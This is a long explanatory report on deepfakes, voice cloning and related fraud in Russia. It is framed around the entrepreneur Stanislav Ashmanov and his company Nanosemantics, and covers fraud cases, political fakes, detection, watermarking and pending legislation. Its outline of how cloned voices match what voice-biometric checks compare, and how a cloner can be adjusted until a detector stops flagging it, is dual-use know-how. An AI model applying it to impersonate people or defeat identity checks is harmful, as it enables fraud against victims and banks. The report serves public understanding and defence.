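# Stanislav Ashmanov on deepfakes, voice cloning and fraud in Russia

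## Who Stanislav Ashmanov is and how voices and faces are copied

Stanislav Ashmanov is a Russian software entrepreneur and trained mathematician who has headed Nanosemantics, a company that builds chatbots, speech recognition and synthetic speech. This work is closely related to deepfakes, which are video, images or sound that a neural network (a program that learns from examples) has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. About 900 unique deepfakes had come to light by September 2026, ten times as many as two and a half years earlier, according to *Поймали в нейросети* (Меркель, 2026), an Izvestia newspaper article that draws on data from VisionLabs, a Russian computer-vision company.

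Stanislav Ashmanov can be confused with Igor Ashmanov, who was born in 1962 and also comments on deepfakes. Igor founded Nanosemantics in 2005 with his wife, Natalya Kaspersky, so a quotation from "Ashmanov, of Nanosemantics" could come from either man. He is managing partner of another company, Ashmanov & Partners, and was once chief operating officer of the internet company Rambler. Igor's father, a mathematician, was also named Stanislav Ashmanov, so even a search on the first name can find the wrong person. A quotation can be safely credited to the younger Stanislav only if it carries the full name and a current job title.

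*Stanislav Ashmanov*, an undated profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, outlines his career. He studied mathematics at Lomonosov Moscow State University from 2009 to 2015 and left with a master's degree. By 2013 he was working as a programmer at a firm called Lexy. From 2015 to 2018 he was co-founder of Ashmanov Neural Networks, which developed machine-learning systems, and chief executive of Nanosemantics. In 2018 he became founding president of the SOVA Foundation.

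Some of these dates are uncertain. The profile places his time as chief executive within 2015–2018 but lists "Chief Executive Officer" as his title at the top, and it doesn't show when it was last updated. No dated source from 2026 confirms that he still runs the company, so the evidence supports only "has headed". The business directory entry *ООО "ЛАБОРАТОРИЯ НАНОСЕМАНТИКА"* gives 16 January 2012 as the registration date of the present legal entity, which was still active in February 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict 2005, since a business can be older than its current legal entity. The company itself counts from 2005 in a sales presentation with project totals for 2022, which advertises 17 years of development.

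Searches under his full name found no statement by him on deepfakes, either in a full interview or as a short comment in a news story. The record does show what his company makes and who it sells to.

### What Nanosemantics sells

In that presentation, Nanosemantics says it has more than 180 staff and lists clients including the banks VTB and Sber and Russia's Ministry of Digital Development. It sells speech recognition, which turns speech into text, and speech synthesis, which turns text into speech. The company advertises 88% recognition accuracy on noisy telephone recordings but does not define accuracy; if the figure counts words, about one in eight is wrong. It trained its synthesiser on 40 hours of Russian speech, and customers can adjust the speed and pitch of the output.

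Alongside these two products, the company sells tools that analyse a voice instead of transcribing it. They estimate a speaker's sex, age and emotion, detect answering machines, and check a person's identity by the sound of their speech (voice biometrics). The catalogue lists no deepfake detector and no voice cloning, which is synthesis that imitates one particular person. However, the catalogue is about four years old, and a company in this field could easily have added either since.

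In June 2026 the company also added speech recognition and synthesis to the anti-fraud system of Energobank, a regional bank in Tatarstan with 28 offices, according to *«Наносемантика» внедрила речевые технологии в антифрод-систему АКБ «Энергобанк»* (2026), an item on the Russian technology news site CNews. An anti-fraud system looks for suspicious payments. When it flags one, the bank has to find out quickly whether the customer meant to make it, and call-centre staff have traditionally done this by telephone. Speech technology automates part of this call. Synthesis voices the question, and recognition turns the customer's answer into text that the bank's software can act on. The aim is to process incidents automatically and reach customers sooner.

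The project speeds up payment checks, which is different from detecting deepfakes because nobody has to decide whether a voice is real. It may well stop some frauds that began with a cloned voice, because a customer who is asked "did you send this money?" gets a second chance to think, but it would do the same for a fraud that began with a text message. One drawback, which comes more from the method than from this particular bank, is that customers who have learned to distrust unexpected calls about their accounts now receive genuine ones in a synthetic voice.

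In August 2026 Nanosemantics presented Quorum, a platform that transcribes, minutes and analyses business meetings. CNews reported in *«Наносемантика» представила корпоративную платформу Quorum* (2026) that it runs on the client's own servers, so recordings stay on the building's network. The company's sales argument is that cloud transcription puts confidential information at risk. Voice cloning is another reason to protect the recordings, since they contain clear speech by named executives.

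Someone who runs a company like this learns firsthand how much speech it takes to make a convincing synthetic voice, which mistakes reveal that it is fake, and how badly a telephone line degrades sound. Ashmanov would be a credible source on those matters. He would learn much less from his work about how many Russians lose money to cloned voices, because banks, telephone operators and the police hold those figures.

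It also gives him commercial incentives, some of which conflict. Alarm about telephone fraud helps to sell speech technology to banks. Strict rules on consent or labelling (a notice that AI made the content) would add costs for any seller of synthetic speech, and the ministry on the client list helps shape Russian policy on AI. Voice biometrics is the most delicate case, because every improvement in cloning makes it harder to defend. Banks are adopting voice identification because customers find it convenient, but a researcher interviewed by ITMO News, the news service of a St Petersburg university, warns that this convenience comes at the expense of security.

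### Copying a voice

When people recognise a caller, they unconsciously note such things as the timbre of the voice and the speaker's manner, according to Kaspersky's *Don't believe your ears* (2023). Voice cloning works because a computer can measure much of what people hear in a voice and then reproduce it. The process has roughly four stages.

Voice cloning starts with a recording of the target. Noise, echo and other voices make the target's voice harder to measure accurately. The ITMO researcher says producing new speech in the same voice is not hard with a good recording.

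The second stage turns the recording into a numerical description of the voice. Software cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. A neural network then boils all this down to a single list of numbers, often a few hundred of them, which engineers call a speaker embedding. The network has learned from many speakers to give similar lists to two recordings of one person, whatever the words, and dissimilar lists to recordings of different people. A common measure of similarity treats the two lists as arrows *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

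similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they move apart. Voice biometrics commonly relies on the same calculation. The system compares the caller's list with the one on file and accepts the caller if the similarity passes a threshold. Cloning threatens this check directly because the cloner's software is designed to match roughly the same quantity that the bank's software checks.

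The third part is the model that generates speech, which can work in two ways. In the first, the model takes a written text *x* and the target's embedding *e* and predicts how that person would pronounce the text, *f*(*x*, *e*). In the second, voice conversion, the model takes someone else's speech *u* instead of text and produces *g*(*u*, *e*). This changes the timbre but keeps the words, and usually the pauses and much of the intonation. Voice conversion needs a person to speak, and a good mimic will get a better result than a bad one.

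Finally, the software turns the model's output into a sound wave that a loudspeaker can play. Some newer systems merge stages, but this breakdown is still a fair guide. Traditional telephone lines make forgery easier because they cut off the highest and lowest frequencies, which removes some of the small flaws that might reveal a synthetic voice.

How much of the target's speech does all this take? The programmer Willison, writing on his weblog in January 2026, quotes the developers of one speech model who report cloning from a three-second sample. Set beside the 40 hours behind the Nanosemantics synthesiser, that looks like a 48,000-fold saving, but the comparison flatters the newer system. Its developers had trained it beforehand on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. The need for data has not gone away; it has moved from the victim to the general stock of recordings,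 and a model that has already heard an enormous variety of voices needs only a hint of where a new one belongs. For anyone worried about their own voice, the practical upshot is grim enough, since a voicemail greeting can run longer than three seconds. (How well a three-second copy would fool a close relative is a separate matter, and the developers' figure does not settle it.)

Faking a voice also takes little skill or money. According to *The Voice of Fraud* (2025), a report by Group-IB, a cybersecurity company that sells protection against such fraud, commercial services typically need only typed text to produce speech in a cloned voice, often for less than the price of a cup of coffee. The makers of these services built them for legitimate purposes.

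Ordinary speech synthesis shares most of this machinery with voice cloning, and people often confuse the two. A bank's robot or a navigation app speaks in a stock voice, which usually belongs to an actor who agreed to record it, and nobody who hears it takes it for an acquaintance. In the notation above, ordinary synthesis is *f*(*x*) with the voice fixed in advance, while cloning adds *e*, the description of one real person. Much of the work in ordinary synthesis goes into the text. Russian spelling doesn't mark stress, so *замок* can mean a castle or a lock depending on which syllable is stressed, and printed Russian tends to omit the two dots that distinguish *ё* from *е*. The Nanosemantics synthesiser has components for both problems. A cloning system for Russian has to solve them too, because a native speaker may notice a wrong stress even in an otherwise perfect voice.

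Replaying a genuine recording involves no synthesis. If a fraudster records someone saying "yes, I confirm" and plays it to a bank's telephone system, the voice is the victim's own, so the recording contains no traces of a neural network for software to detect. Replay fails if the bank asks the caller to repeat a random phrase, whereas a cloned voice can say the phrase. A victim who says "they faked my voice" may be describing a clone, an edited recording, or sometimes just a stranger who sounded similar over a bad line.

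Prepared clips of a cloned voice follow a script, so they fail when the listener asks something unexpected. Live voice conversion avoids this problem because a person listens and replies while software changes their voice. In August 2025, *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work* quoted Group-IB's assessment that live conversion existed but its use in real attacks "remains limited", and that it would become more common as the models grew faster. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) That assessment is more than a year old, and the technology changes quickly.

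### Copying a face

Face swapping works similarly. The St Petersburg Federal Research Center of the Russian Academy of Sciences, СПб ФИЦ РАН (2025), defines it as laying a false face over a person's original image. The software finds the face in the picture and works out its angle, expression and lighting. A neural network that has learned the target's appearance then draws the target's face in the same pose and light, and the software blends the edges into the hair and neck. With a recording, the software can spend longer on each frame. In a video call it must complete all these steps perhaps 25 times a second, which leaves less time to correct mistakes when a hand crosses the face or the head turns sharply. The center's researchers built a prototype detector for swapped faces with video calls in mind.

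VisionLabs distinguishes face swapping from face reenactment and face synthesis, according to Дешкина's 2025 slides, *Профессиональная проверка фактов vs автоматизированные решения*. Face reenactment keeps the victim's own face but changes its movements, so that a genuine portrait seems to talk. Face synthesis creates the face of a person who does not exist. The slides define a deepfake as any content generated by a neural network, which includes invented faces even though they impersonate nobody. Comparing Russian deepfake figures therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

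A digital double is a synthetic version of a particular person that combines a swapped or reenacted face with a cloned voice. Picture and sound often come from separate models, so someone has to match the lips to the words, and viewers can notice a poor match. Whether the person consented is a separate question from how the double is made. HSE's *How to Film Bruce Willis in His Absence* describes a round table at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that discussed both recreating film stars of the past and audio deepfakes that replace real telephone calls.

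Nanosemantics also works on face recognition. One of its systems compares people in video footage with a database of 13,000 well-known people in Russia and, according to the company, identifies them with more than 90% accuracy. It would probably identify a good face swap as the person whose face was copied.

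## Fraud calls, false political videos and imitations of public figures

People in Russia use cloned voices and faces to steal money, spread political falsehoods and imitate public figures, and one fake can serve several of these purposes. No statement by Stanislav Ashmanov on deepfakes turned up, including on those of Ukrainian politicians, so the claims that can be checked against Russian statistics come from the central bank, other experts and the press.

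### Fraud by telephone and messenger

In August 2024, Russia's central bank warned that fraudsters use a neural network to make a realistic video of someone, then contact that person's relatives and friends in their name and ask for money. www1.ru's *Not in Their Own Voice* (2024), which reported the warning, adds that scammers used a deepfake of the singer Larisa Dolina to take out a loan of 50 million roubles. That would be a different kind of fraud, because the deepfake would have to convince a lender, who normally checks documents, whereas a friend may act on a familiar face alone.

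The cybersecurity analyst Vladimir Ulyanov said in October 2026 that a fraudster needs 20–30 seconds of recorded speech to copy a voice, according to the state broadcaster RT in *Аналитик Ульянов* (2026). The developers of one speech model advertise that it needs only three seconds, but a single voice message could supply even the longer recording.

It is harder to find out how often such frauds happen. According to an undated PLUSworld article, *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal. How will Russia respond?*, the Bank of Russia reported a 2.5-fold rise in deepfake fraud over a year. The bank's own publication of the figure was not found, and the rise is hard to interpret without it. Cases could have gone from 40 to 100 or from 40,000 to 100,000. It is also unclear whether the bank counted attempts or only successful thefts, and whether it relied on technical examination of recordings or on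 what victims told their own banks.

Such a figure could also include other uses of AI. In the same article, Maxim Buzinov, who runs a research laboratory at the Russian cybersecurity company Solar, says that large language models have made it much easier for novices to start attacking people. Ulyanov also said that neural networks help fraudsters write persuasive messages and automate calls and mailings. None of this requires copying anyone's face or voice, so fraud that uses AI can rise without a rise in deepfake fraud.

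Alexander Thomas, PR director of the AI centre at the telecoms company MTS, said in November 2026 that the deepfake problem is real but slightly exaggerated, because it has not reached a mass scale (Николаев (2026), *Эксперт в области ИИ рассказал, как бороться с дипфейками*, for the state news service Vesti). He could be right even if the central bank's figure is accurate, since something rare can more than double and still be rare.

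MTS's own AI business has also publicised the threat. It and the consultancy B1 surveyed 39 business representatives, most of them heads of large companies. *«Регуляторный топор» против фейков* (2026), an article in a Russian banking magazine, reports that 36 of them, or 92%, called deepfakes and spoofing (posing as someone else to get past a check) a real threat to business. The survey measured how worried they were and combined the two threats in one question, so it can't show how much money deepfakes cost anyone.

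The magazine also describes a 2025 experiment in which the company showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them generated by a neural network. More than 60% of participants could not tell the fakes from the real photographs, and 81% took one particular fake for real. This is better evidence that people are easy to fool, although looking at a stranger's photograph is quite different from listening to your own son on the telephone.

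Many frauds that victims might blame on a deepfake need no synthetic voice. A fraudster who takes over someone's messenger account can write to all their contacts, who will see a familiar name and photograph and a genuine history of earlier messages. A human caller can read from a script and claim to be a bank employee or an investigator, whose voice the victim has never heard. Cloning helps only when the victim knows the voice or face being copied. A hijacked account often contains old voice messages, which the fraudster can use to clone the owner's voice.

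The reported 2.5-fold rise is not broken down by method, and banks would have trouble separating the methods even if they tried. Most people don't record their calls, so often the only evidence of a cloned voice is the victim's memory of who it sounded like.

Falling prices are one plausible reason for any growth. In November 2026 CNews reported in *Дипфейки для обмана пользователей мошенниками стали массовыми* that making a deepfake had become 100 times cheaper and that incidents were multiplying as a result. But if price had been the main obstacle, such a fall should have produced far more than a 2.5-fold rise. This comparison is rough, since the two figures may cover different periods. Besides making the fake, a fraudster also has to find the victim, keep them talking and collect the money.

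A deepfake could pay for itself in a theft worth millions of roubles even at the old price. The lower price matters more for small thefts, which an expensive fake would have made unprofitable. If CNews is right about prices, the most likely effect is that fraudsters will start using deepfakes on people with modest savings.

### Political disinformation

The most detailed Russian count of deepfakes comes from Dialog Regions, a nonprofit that tracks false content on the Russian internet. Its slides, *Опыт противодействия АНО «Диалог Регионы» генеративному контенту* (2026), give the number of deepfakes it found each quarter.

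| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 2024 | 4 | 5 | 46 | 29 | 84 |
| 2025 | 68 | 93 | 178 | 288 | 627 |

The numbers first jumped in the summer of 2024. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region that August, and the slides mark the event on a timeline of fakes in general. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and some of the later growth may also reflect better detection of deepfakes.

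Dialog Regions also counts fakes of every kind, including false text and miscaptioned pictures. It found 12 million in 2023, 7.4 million in 2024 and 8 million in 2025. Total fakes therefore fell by a third from 2023 to 2025, while deepfakes rose 26-fold. By these counts, fewer than one fake in 12,000 is a deepfake. That probably understates the share of deepfakes, because the total for all fakes most likely includes every repost, while the deepfake total, in the hundreds, looks like a count of original videos. Even so, the slides contain no evidence that deepfakes have replaced simpler kinds of fakes.

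In October 2026, Merkel reported in Izvestia a count of about 900 "unique" deepfakes, which presumably means that each video is counted once, however often it is reposted. Dialog Regions may define "deepfake" more narrowly than VisionLabs, which supplied Izvestia's data and includes invented faces. Neither total separates political videos from advertising scams or jokes, so neither measures political disinformation specifically.

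It is also unclear whether the 900 is a total for 2026 or a running total over several years. If it covers only January to August 2026, the average is roughly 110 deepfakes a month. Dialog Regions found 96 a month in the last quarter of 2025, so growth would have slowed sharply. If it is a running total, the slowdown is greater, because Dialog Regions had already found 735 deepfakes by the end of 2025, which would leave only about 165 for the next eight months. The first reading fits better with Izvestia's statement that the number grew tenfold in two and a half years, because Dialog Regions found 84 in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the rapid growth of 2025 did not continue into 2026 on either reading, although Izvestia's headline about a tenfold rise suggests that it did.

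The heads of Russian regions have become frequent targets. In July 2026 a fake video of Alexander Brechalov, the head of the republic of Udmurtia, appeared on social media, as RT reported in *В Удмуртии предупредили о дипфейке с участием главы республики* (2026). The video was about damage to an oil depot, according to the Moscow news channel Moscow 24 in *Мошенники распространили дипфейк с главой Удмуртии о повреждении нефтебазы* (2026), and a regional government centre confirmed that it had been made with neural networks. Both outlets attribute it to "fraudsters", although a false report about an oil depot looks more like an attempt to cause alarm than to steal. Using the word this loosely makes it even harder to separate fraud from politics in statistics.

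In another case, in August 2026, a government centre in Kazakhstan exposed clips in which two Russian performers, Sergei Bezrukov and Sergei Glushko, seemed to complain about Kazakh migration policy. The footage was genuine, but the forgers had replaced the men's words with generated voices and spread the clips through anonymous messenger accounts. According to *В Казахстане разоблачили дипфейки, изображающие Безрукова и Тарзана* (Петров, 2026), the centre traced Glushko's footage to a recording from August 2021 and Bezrukov's to an interview from July 2026. Finding the original recording is a very convincing way to expose this kind of fake, but it takes time and works only if the original is public.

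In the summer of 2026, pro-Kremlin channels on the messenger Telegram also spread deepfakes in which two Ukrainian members of parliament appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), which summarises research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The article argues that even partial belief in such a video can weaken trust in what the same politicians really say later.

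That argument is plausible, but the number of views can't confirm it, because it doesn't show how many people believed the clips or how many of those people were Ukrainians whose support for the war the forgers hoped to weaken. The audience of a pro-Kremlin channel presumably includes many people who already wanted Ukraine to surrender. Шомова's *«Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…»* (2025), an academic article on political deepfakes in Russia, takes its title from a Pushkin poem ("Ah, it is not hard to deceive me") whose speaker then admits that he is glad to be deceived.

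Election campaigns have a reason to use deepfakes, mostly against their opponents. In August 2026, shortly before elections to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, the newspaper Vedomosti explained in *Почему нейросети не будут массово использовать в агитации накануне выборов* (2026) why parties would make little use of AI in their campaigning. It also described AI as a weapon against opponents. This makes sense, because a party can film its own candidate but can't get an opponent to record damaging statements.

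### The false governor of Irkutsk

Scammers also used fake video and audio of celebrities and military figures to collect donations before the Defender of the Fatherland holiday in February 2026, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Fraudulent Fundraising Scams in Russia* (2026). In the costliest case in these sources that involves an official, a pensioner in Ust-Ilimsk, a town in the Irkutsk region of Siberia, gave fraudsters 26 million roubles that autumn.

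ПРАЙМ's *Цифровой двойник главы Приангарья похитил 26 миллионов рублей у пенсионерки* (2026) gives the police account of a fraud against a pensioner that lasted more than a month. A caller claiming to be from the governor's reception office persuaded her to download a program. A man posing as the governor, Igor Kobzev, then video-called her and said she was implicated in illegal financing of "unfriendly countries", a Russian official term for states that have imposed sanctions. Next, a supposed officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, instructed her to withdraw all her money and give it to a courier. She withdrew more than 32 million roubles and handed over most of it.

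The police saved the remaining 6 million. They went to her home after receiving a tip, but she refused to listen until they called in medics and rescue workers, according to СИА's *«Губернатор» в Иркутской области развел пенсионерку на 26 млн рублей* (2026). They have since opened a criminal case.

Kobzev himself said this was a deepfake. He wrote on the messenger Max that neural networks had learned to copy people's voices and faces, and that criminals had repeatedly used his digital double to deceive residents of the region. The police account describes a criminal who posed as Kobzev on a video call and used his image, but it does not mention a neural network, and neither news report describes a technical examination. A live face swap is still a likely explanation, since many residents know the governor's face and there is plenty of footage of him to copy. A short prepared clip is also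 possible, especially if the impostor did most of the talking and allowed few questions.

The fake governor's only role was to make the story believable and frighten the woman. The "FSB officer" told her to hand over cash, and playing him required no technology because she didn't know what a real officer would look or sound like. Without the video call, this would be a familiar telephone fraud with a script and a courier. The call may have been what convinced a careful victim, but the month of persuasion probably mattered at least as much. By the end she would not believe the real police officers at her door.

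Fraudsters used similar methods in other cases. A week earlier, СИА's *«Губернатор» развел жительницу Иркутской области на 4 млн рублей* (2026) had reported that a caller using the governor's name took 4 million roubles from another woman in the region. Нещименко (2026), in *Женщина отдала 26 млн аферистам, создавшим цифрового двойника главы Приангарья*, links to an October report about a man in Primorye, on the Pacific coast, who transferred money after a video call with a "governor". Governors suit this kind of fraud because they have authority and often appear on video, but few of their constituents know them well enough to notice small errors in how they speak.

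Cases like these probably don't appear in the counts by Dialog Regions and Izvestia. Those counts seem to cover material that circulates publicly, and a video call to one pensioner leaves nothing online to find. Deepfake fraud could therefore keep rising even if the number of public deepfakes stopped growing.

### Digital Zhirinovsky

The Digital Zhirinovsky project also imitates a politician, but openly. Vladimir Zhirinovsky led the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia (LDPR), a far-right nationalist party, until his death in April 2022. On the first anniversary of his death, the party, now led by Leonid Slutsky, announced a "political algorithm" that would answer questions based on Zhirinovsky's speeches, according to *Russians plan to create neural network based on dead right-wing politician* (Roshchina, 2023).

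The party showed a first version at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that June. It had Zhirinovsky's voice and personality, could answer questions and made predictions, The Moscow Times (2023) reported. Whether or not it was asked about Ukraine, it kept to the party's line that the war would continue until Russians were safe and that Russian victory was "inevitable". The party later released a text-based version as a Telegram bot, which drew on his speeches, interviews and books, according to an RT story archived by News Sniffer.

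One of Nanosemantics' managers connects the company to the project. Startup Village's *Ilya Ivanov*, a biography on the website of a Russian technology conference, lists Nanosemantics as Ivanov's employer and calls him one of the project's key developers. He also builds complex 3D avatars, which is consistent with work on a talking figure on a screen. The biography doesn't establish whether the party hired the company, what it paid, or whether Ashmanov took part in the work, and no comment by Ashmanov on the project was found.

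Critics objected more to what the imitation Zhirinovsky said than to the imitation itself. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, described an "ethereal, electric blue" video in which he promised Ukraine's liberation "from the Nazis", and contrasted this confidence with Russia's battlefield losses. It saw the project as a sign of a weak Russian AI industry and expected sanctions and rigid ideology to ruin that industry. CEPA did not need to warn anyone that the video was fake, because the audience knew that Zhirinovsky was dead.

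Consent does not explain the difference between this project and the false governor. Kobzev never agreed to the use of his face, and Zhirinovsky could not have approved his double's remarks, because the party announced the project a year after he died. Even if he had given general permission while alive, it could hardly have covered opinions about events he did not live to see. Those opinions belong to the party and its developers, who gained the use of a famous politician's voice when he could no longer disagree with them.

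Digital Zhirinovsky differs in intent from the Irkutsk fraud, where the aim was theft. Intent distinguishes it less well from the fakes of Ukrainian politicians, because their makers also wanted to influence opinion about the war. The clearest difference from those fakes is that viewers of Digital Zhirinovsky knew they were watching a machine, whereas the Ukrainian videos could work as intended only if viewers thought they were real. The governor's video call likewise depended on the woman believing it was real.

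Disclosure does not protect the dead man's interests, and Russian legislators have considered a stricter rule. *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* (www1.ru, 2026) reported that a Duma committee recommended amendments in April 2026 that would ban the voices and images of dead or fictional people from campaign material. Campaigns would need written consent to use a living person's face or voice. Under this rule, the LDPR could not campaign with its digital Zhirinovsky even if it labelled every clip. A living politician could still agree to a synthetic video of himself, but his consent alone would not tell voters that he had never said the words.

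## Detection, labelling and the measures Ashmanov proposes

No proposals by Stanislav Ashmanov on detection, labelling or protection against fraud turned up either. Other Russian specialists and members of parliament have made many, including calling people back and imposing longer prison sentences.

### Looking for flaws and calling back

Public advice on deepfakes often lists flaws to watch for, but a poor connection can produce most of the same flaws in a genuine call. A fake face may blink too rarely, its edges may blur around the hair and ears, or its lips may move out of sync with the words. A fake voice may sound metallic or pause in odd places. A fraudster can blame a bad connection for whatever the victim notices.

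Developers are also removing these flaws from their models. RT reported in October 2026 that Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI systems at ITMO University in St Petersburg, considers a well-made deepfake now practically impossible to tell from a genuine recording. In August, in RT на русском's *IT-эксперт Кашенков* (2026), the digital-hygiene expert Roman Kashenkov still offered signs of a fraudulent call, but warned that voice and picture alone were becoming less reliable guides. Both men can be right, since many fraudsters make bad fakes. An obvious flaw is still a good reason to hang up, but not finding one is little evidence that the call is genuine.

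In 2025, MWS AI, the AI business of MTS, tested how well people can spot fake photographs without help. According to the banking magazine's article, 60% or more failed to tell fakes from real pictures. That can't be everyone who made a mistake, because one fake alone fooled 81%. People must have been able to pass with some mistakes, and without knowing the pass mark, nobody can say how badly the 60% did. The 81% is for a single picture, probably the most deceptive of the four, so it overstates how often a typical fake succeeds.

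The test was easier than real life in one respect, because participants presumably knew that some of the photographs would be fake, as four in ten were. A parent who gets a call that sounds like their daughter has no such warning, but can ask the caller questions. An experiment without calls can't show which difference matters more.

In an interview with Vesti in November 2026, Alexander Thomas of MTS advised people to call the other person back if they have any doubt, and never to send money or share data while the doubt remains. Calling back works however convincing the clone is, because the fraudster controls the incoming call but not the phone of the person they are imitating.

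The number to call back has to come from the victim's own address book, since a number the caller offers may lead back to the caller. An ordinary phone call is also safer than a call through a messenger, where someone may have hijacked the account. A fraudster could still answer the phone call after taking over the real person's SIM card, but would have to commit that second crime first.

Few people have their governor's number, though the pensioner in the Irkutsk case could have called the governor's office on a published line. But Thomas's rule applies only when someone has doubts, and a good fraud leaves the victim with none. A family or an accounts department can avoid this problem by calling back about every unexpected request for money, whether or not it seems suspicious.

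### Detectors and telephone lines

A detector is a program that estimates whether a recording is synthetic. Its developers collect many genuine and fake recordings and train a neural network to separate them. The program measures features of a new recording, such as how its energy is spread across frequencies or how much the pitch wavers, and combines them into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the program flags the recording as synthetic. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

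Choosing the features is itself a research problem. In *Модуль выявления применения AI-VC в аудиосообщениях*, a 2025 paper from the LETI electrotechnical university in St Petersburg, Мирошников and Шульженко picked out those most typical of AI voice conversion and proposed a detection module for voice messages in a smartphone messenger. Voice messages are a sensible place to start because the program has the whole recording before the phone's owner plays it and can spend a few seconds analysing it, whereas in a live call the victim may have agreed to pay by then.

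The face-swap detector from СПб ФИЦ РАН would be no help with an ordinary telephone call, which has no picture.

Telephone calls are also hard for voice detectors. A traditional line cuts the sound to roughly 300–3,400 hertz, and mobile networks often alter it more. To save capacity, the caller's handset sends a compact description of the speech, and the receiving handset rebuilds the sound from it, so even a genuine voice arrives as a partial reconstruction. Compression removes some traces of a voice generator and adds artificial traces to genuine calls, so a detector will tend to miss more fakes and raise more false alarms. Training detectors on compressed recordings helps, but it can't recover sound lost in transmission.

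New generators are also a problem, because a detector learns to recognise the mistakes of the generators in its training material, and newer models make different mistakes, or fewer. Someone building a voice cloner can also run a published detector on its output and adjust the cloner until the detector no longer flags it. A detector's accuracy on clean studio speech made with 2024 software is a poor guide to its accuracy on a telephone call in December 2026.

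### False alarms

Even an accurate detector would struggle if a telephone operator ran it on every call, because nearly all calls are genuine. Take an invented example in which 100 of 100,000 calls are fake. The detector catches 95% of fakes and has a false alarm rate of 5%, which means that it wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls. The share of its alarms that are right is

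95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

More than 98 of every 100 warnings would interrupt a genuine call, and people would soon learn to ignore them. For half the warnings to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one genuine call in a thousand while still catching 95% of the fakes. The five fakes it misses are also dangerous, because a customer who knows that software is checking the line may trust a fake call more.

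A much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be right if the operator used it only on suspicious calls. Suppose it checks only calls that come just before an unusual payment to a new recipient, and one in ten of those calls is fake. Among 1,000 such calls, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 45 of the 900 genuine ones, so about 68% of its alarms are right. Operators and banks would have to share data to do this, because operators don't normally see payments and banks don't normally hear their customers' private calls. Energobank's automated payment checks avoid this problem because they don't listen in on other calls.

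### Labels and watermarks

A detector has to work out how a recording was made after the fact, whereas labelling and watermarking rely on the maker to mark it at the start. A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption reading "made with AI", and a watermark is a hidden signal that software can recognise later. Anyone can crop a caption out of the corner of a video, but a watermark can run through the whole picture, which makes it harder to remove, though not impossible. *Технологии маркировки изображений, сгенерированных с помощью нейросетевых моделей*, a talk summary on a Belarusian State University website, covers how to embed a watermark in an image's pixels and how to extract it. Its examples are SynthID, Google's watermark, and C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin.

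In Russian the two are easy to confuse, because *маркировка* ("marking") can mean either. In a November 2025 lecture, *Маркировка данных. Борьба с дипфейками*, Yuri Markin of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming defined the word broadly as putting signs on an object to identify it, such as a brand logo. In his May 2026 slides, *Технологические возможности маркировки контента*, he used it specifically for digital watermarks. Watermarks have uses besides identifying AI-generated content, such as proving ownership or tracing how copies spread.

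A headline about "marking" AI content may therefore refer to a caption or a hidden watermark. The difference matters for enforcement because a platform's software could detect a watermark in an uploaded video even if viewers noticed nothing, whereas a caption works only on people who read it. Neither is much use in a telephone call, where there is nowhere to put a caption and compression may destroy the watermark.

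### Russian law at the end of 2026

On 8 July 2026 the Duma adopted a basic law on AI, which makes labelling optional for users. Anyone who uses a large foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on huge amounts of data) to make audio or visual material may put a warning on it, RIA Novosti reported. Sites and programs that distribute information in Russian or Russia's other languages and have more than 500,000 users a day must give users the technical means to add the warning on their personal pages. Neither the official text nor confirmation of when the law takes effect was found.

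The user and the company that provides the model agree on the format of the warning. Each service could end up with a different label, which would make labels harder for viewers to recognise and for software to detect. A small program built only to clone voices might not count as a large foundation model.

Attempts to make labelling compulsory have made less progress. The law firm KKMP describes two bills before the Duma in November 2025. No. 1069302-8 would require labels on synthetic video, and its companion, No. 1069331-8, would penalise people who left them off. The advertising trade site Sostav reports that in June 2026 the Duma rejected a compulsory labelling bill, possibly No. 1069302-8, because deputies thought the requirement too hard to put into practice.

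Two more proposals appeared in August. Nina Ostanina and three other deputies introduced a bill on content that foundation models have created or altered, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper. RIA Novosti reported that the sponsors belong to the Communist group and that their bill would make whoever provides access to the model responsible for labelling. A working group's draft amendments to the AI law and the Civil Code might instead require users to label what they make, CNews reported. Searches found no report that either proposal had become law by December.

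The Communists' approach looks more practical. A few companies are easier to supervise than millions of users, and a fraudster who relies on a mainstream service can't choose to leave the mark out. However, he can still avoid the mark by downloading a model and running it on his own computer.

Russian law does not directly ban deepfakes, although the Civil Code limits their use, the lawyer Boris Gerasin explained in September 2026, according to RT. Using a deepfake to commit fraud is already punishable as fraud, so legislators have concentrated on lengthening the sentence. In July, LDPR deputies and two senators proposed making the use of deepfakes an aggravating circumstance, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. The bill would apply to material that imitates words or actions a real person never said or did, or that shows a person invented by AI, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's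 newspaper. It would therefore cover a generated "bank employee" who resembles no real person.

The Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, drafted a much broader rule. It covers any crime that involves information and communication technologies, including AI, according to BFM.ru's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026). Read literally, it would apply even to fraud committed over an ordinary telephone. If nearly every remote fraud carried a longer sentence, the rule would give criminals no particular reason to avoid deepfakes.

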